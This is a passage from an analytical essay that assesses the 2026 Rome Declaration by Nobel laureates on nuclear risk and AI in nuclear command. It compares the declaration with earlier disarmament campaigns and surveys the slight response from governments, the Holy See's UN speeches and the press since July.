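| Landmines | sympathetic ministers | total ban | broad coalition | treaty in 1997, without the largest powers |
| TPNW | governments without nuclear weapons | total ban | smaller coalition | treaty in force, no arsenals cut |

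Every campaign in the table made a specific demand, but not all of them relied on a mass movement. The limits on missile defence owed more to specialists. Access to governments seems to matter most when only two of them control the weapon in question, and campaigners then need access to both. None of these campaigns changed the policy of a nuclear-armed state that saw no advantage in changing it.

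Five cases cannot prove any of this, and the sample is biased because people remember the campaigns that were followed by a treaty. Some appeals with famous signatories and sensible demands failed.

The Chicago Declaration may not have changed policy. It contained 14 requests, had the support of 129 laureates, and led to a discussion at Norway's UN mission in October 2025. Its first request was to reaffirm the halt on nuclear testing, but later that month President Trump announced, in vague terms, that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. New START then expired without a successor. Brian Schmidt told Truthout that the declaration had not yet "changed the dial". Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who helped to write it, had never expected officials to stop what they were doing because "the laureates have spoken". She compared the declaration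 to a single demonstration, which achieves little unless others follow.

### Would the Assembly's methods work?

Schmidt argued for meeting at the Vatican on the grounds that a pope can reach two billion people. That figure is high, since the Church counts about 1.4 billion members, though popes also have listeners outside it. A bigger problem is that Catholics are a small minority in Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, although they are a large group in France and the United States. The Holy See also has no formal diplomatic relations with China or North Korea.

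The test-ban talks suggest that the Vatican may be more useful as a go-between than as a source of public appeals. John XXIII could help Cousins because Kennedy and Khrushchev were both willing to listen to the pope. Leo XIV might play a similar part between Washington and Moscow, but the Rome Declaration, signed by 200 visitors, does not require him to, and he does not appear to have promoted it in public.

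Schmidt also argues that nuclear danger can unite people. He told Truthout that nobody he had met, from the far left to the far right, thought a nuclear war would be a good thing. This is surely true, but supporters of deterrence also agree, and conclude that their country needs more weapons.

Mares reports that David Gross expects change to come from public pressure rather than from government leaders. History partly supports him. In a 1998 study of American policy, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf found that protest had sometimes helped push governments into arms control talks. But Gross hopes for more than talks, and Gorbachev's moratorium shows how much can depend on one leader.

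Lack of knowledge may not be the main obstacle to protest, though Gross also assumes that young people would march if they knew the danger. In a YouGov survey that Truthout cites, 69% of Americans thought nuclear weapons made the world more dangerous, but only 49% approved of reducing their own country's arsenal. Grego says voters rarely ask members of Congress about the subject, so people seem to have opinions about it without making it a priority.

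Earlier movements organised around visible threats, such as fallout in milk or new missiles arriving in Western Europe, but the public cannot see software in a secret warning centre. A serious accident might change that, but campaigners cannot plan for one.

According to the Nobel Laureate Assembly's website, the Chicago organisers also wanted to "directly engage with policymakers". Of their aims, this one best fits the history of such appeals, but the Rome meeting was weakest here because no nuclear-armed state appears to have sent a delegation. Thomas Countryman, a former American diplomat who chairs the Arms Control Association's board, told Truthout that leaders in Washington, Moscow and Beijing now listen far more often to people who want more nuclear weapons than to those who want fewer. He thought a single leader with enough courage could begin to reverse this.

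By these standards, the Rome Declaration has one promising demand, the rule against automated launch decisions. It is specific, and most nuclear-armed states already accept something close to it. The other demands are vaguer or ask governments to give up much more. No government has taken the lead in the way Canada did on the landmine ban.

### What has happened since July?

By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since the signing of the Rome Declaration. Pauling's petition came six years before the test ban, and the landmine campaign took five years to produce a treaty, so it is too early to draw conclusions from the absence of a treaty. However, there are few early signs of momentum.

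The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly invites anyone to sign online, but it does not seem to have published a total number of signatures or a list of laureates who joined after July. The Chicago organisers publicised their list of laureates as it grew, so the lack of a similar update suggests slower growth.

**Governments and the UN.** No government is known to have endorsed the declaration or offered to sponsor its AI treaty. The Holy See has come closest to taking up its subject. Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, its permanent observer at the UN, warned about AI in nuclear systems at least three times in the autumn:

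- On 29 September he said that AI could shorten the time for decisions and add new sources of error, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat rues AI integration into nuclear weapons amid rising rhetoric*.
- In October he asked for responsible human control at all times and said that reducing risks could not replace disarmament, as Dhawa (2026), in *Vatican calls for nuclear disarmament, warns of AI risks*, reports.
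- On 30 November he told the TPNW conference that AI undermines the "rational calculation, predictability and verification" on which deterrence depends. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat hails importance of Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* quotes the passage.

He does not mention the Rome Declaration in any published report of these speeches. In November he warned that AI could reduce the time for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", a phrase from *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat expresses ‘profound concern’ about nuclear landscape*, he also called in October for a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The declaration does not ask for one. He was probably following the encyclical and the Holy See's established policy. The Holy See (2025) had warned the UN about AI in nuclear command nine months before the Assembly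 met.

Even groups involved in the Assembly have made little use of the declaration. IPPNW, which helped initiate the Assembly, did not mention the declaration when it addressed the TPNW conference on 3 December. The Arms Control Association, whose director had spoken at Castel Gandolfo, did not mention it either, although it asked for talks on AI. The conference's call for human control of nuclear weapons resembles the declaration, but the UN General Assembly had called for the same thing a year earlier.

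The organisers do not appear to have announced another assembly, though Clarke reports that they and the participants recognised the need for urgent follow-up. Pugwash spent part of its Rome workshop discussing its future activities but has not said publicly what it will do next. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto had its most lasting effect through the meetings that followed it, so later meetings may also prove a more useful legacy of the assembly than the declaration.

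Most press reports on the declaration appeared within about a week of the signing, in Catholic media and specialist publications. September's coverage came mainly from Clarke, writing for an arms control journal, and Religion Watch, which left open whether the declaration would shape policy or remain "aspirational". By the autumn, reporters writing about the Vatican and nuclear weapons were covering the Holy See's UN speeches.

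In the most substantial assessment, a July commentary from the European Leadership Network, Nikita Gryazin called the declaration a useful starting point whose value would depend on what followed. He also credited it with giving "political momentum" to work on AI and nuclear risk, but that momentum is hard to detect so far. No government or prominent defender of deterrence seems to have published a rebuttal. That is probably a bad sign for the campaign, since officials opposed earlier appeals because they thought the public might listen. A Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling in 1960 to explain how he had collected his signatures, and the Reagan White House argued with the bishops over their drafts.
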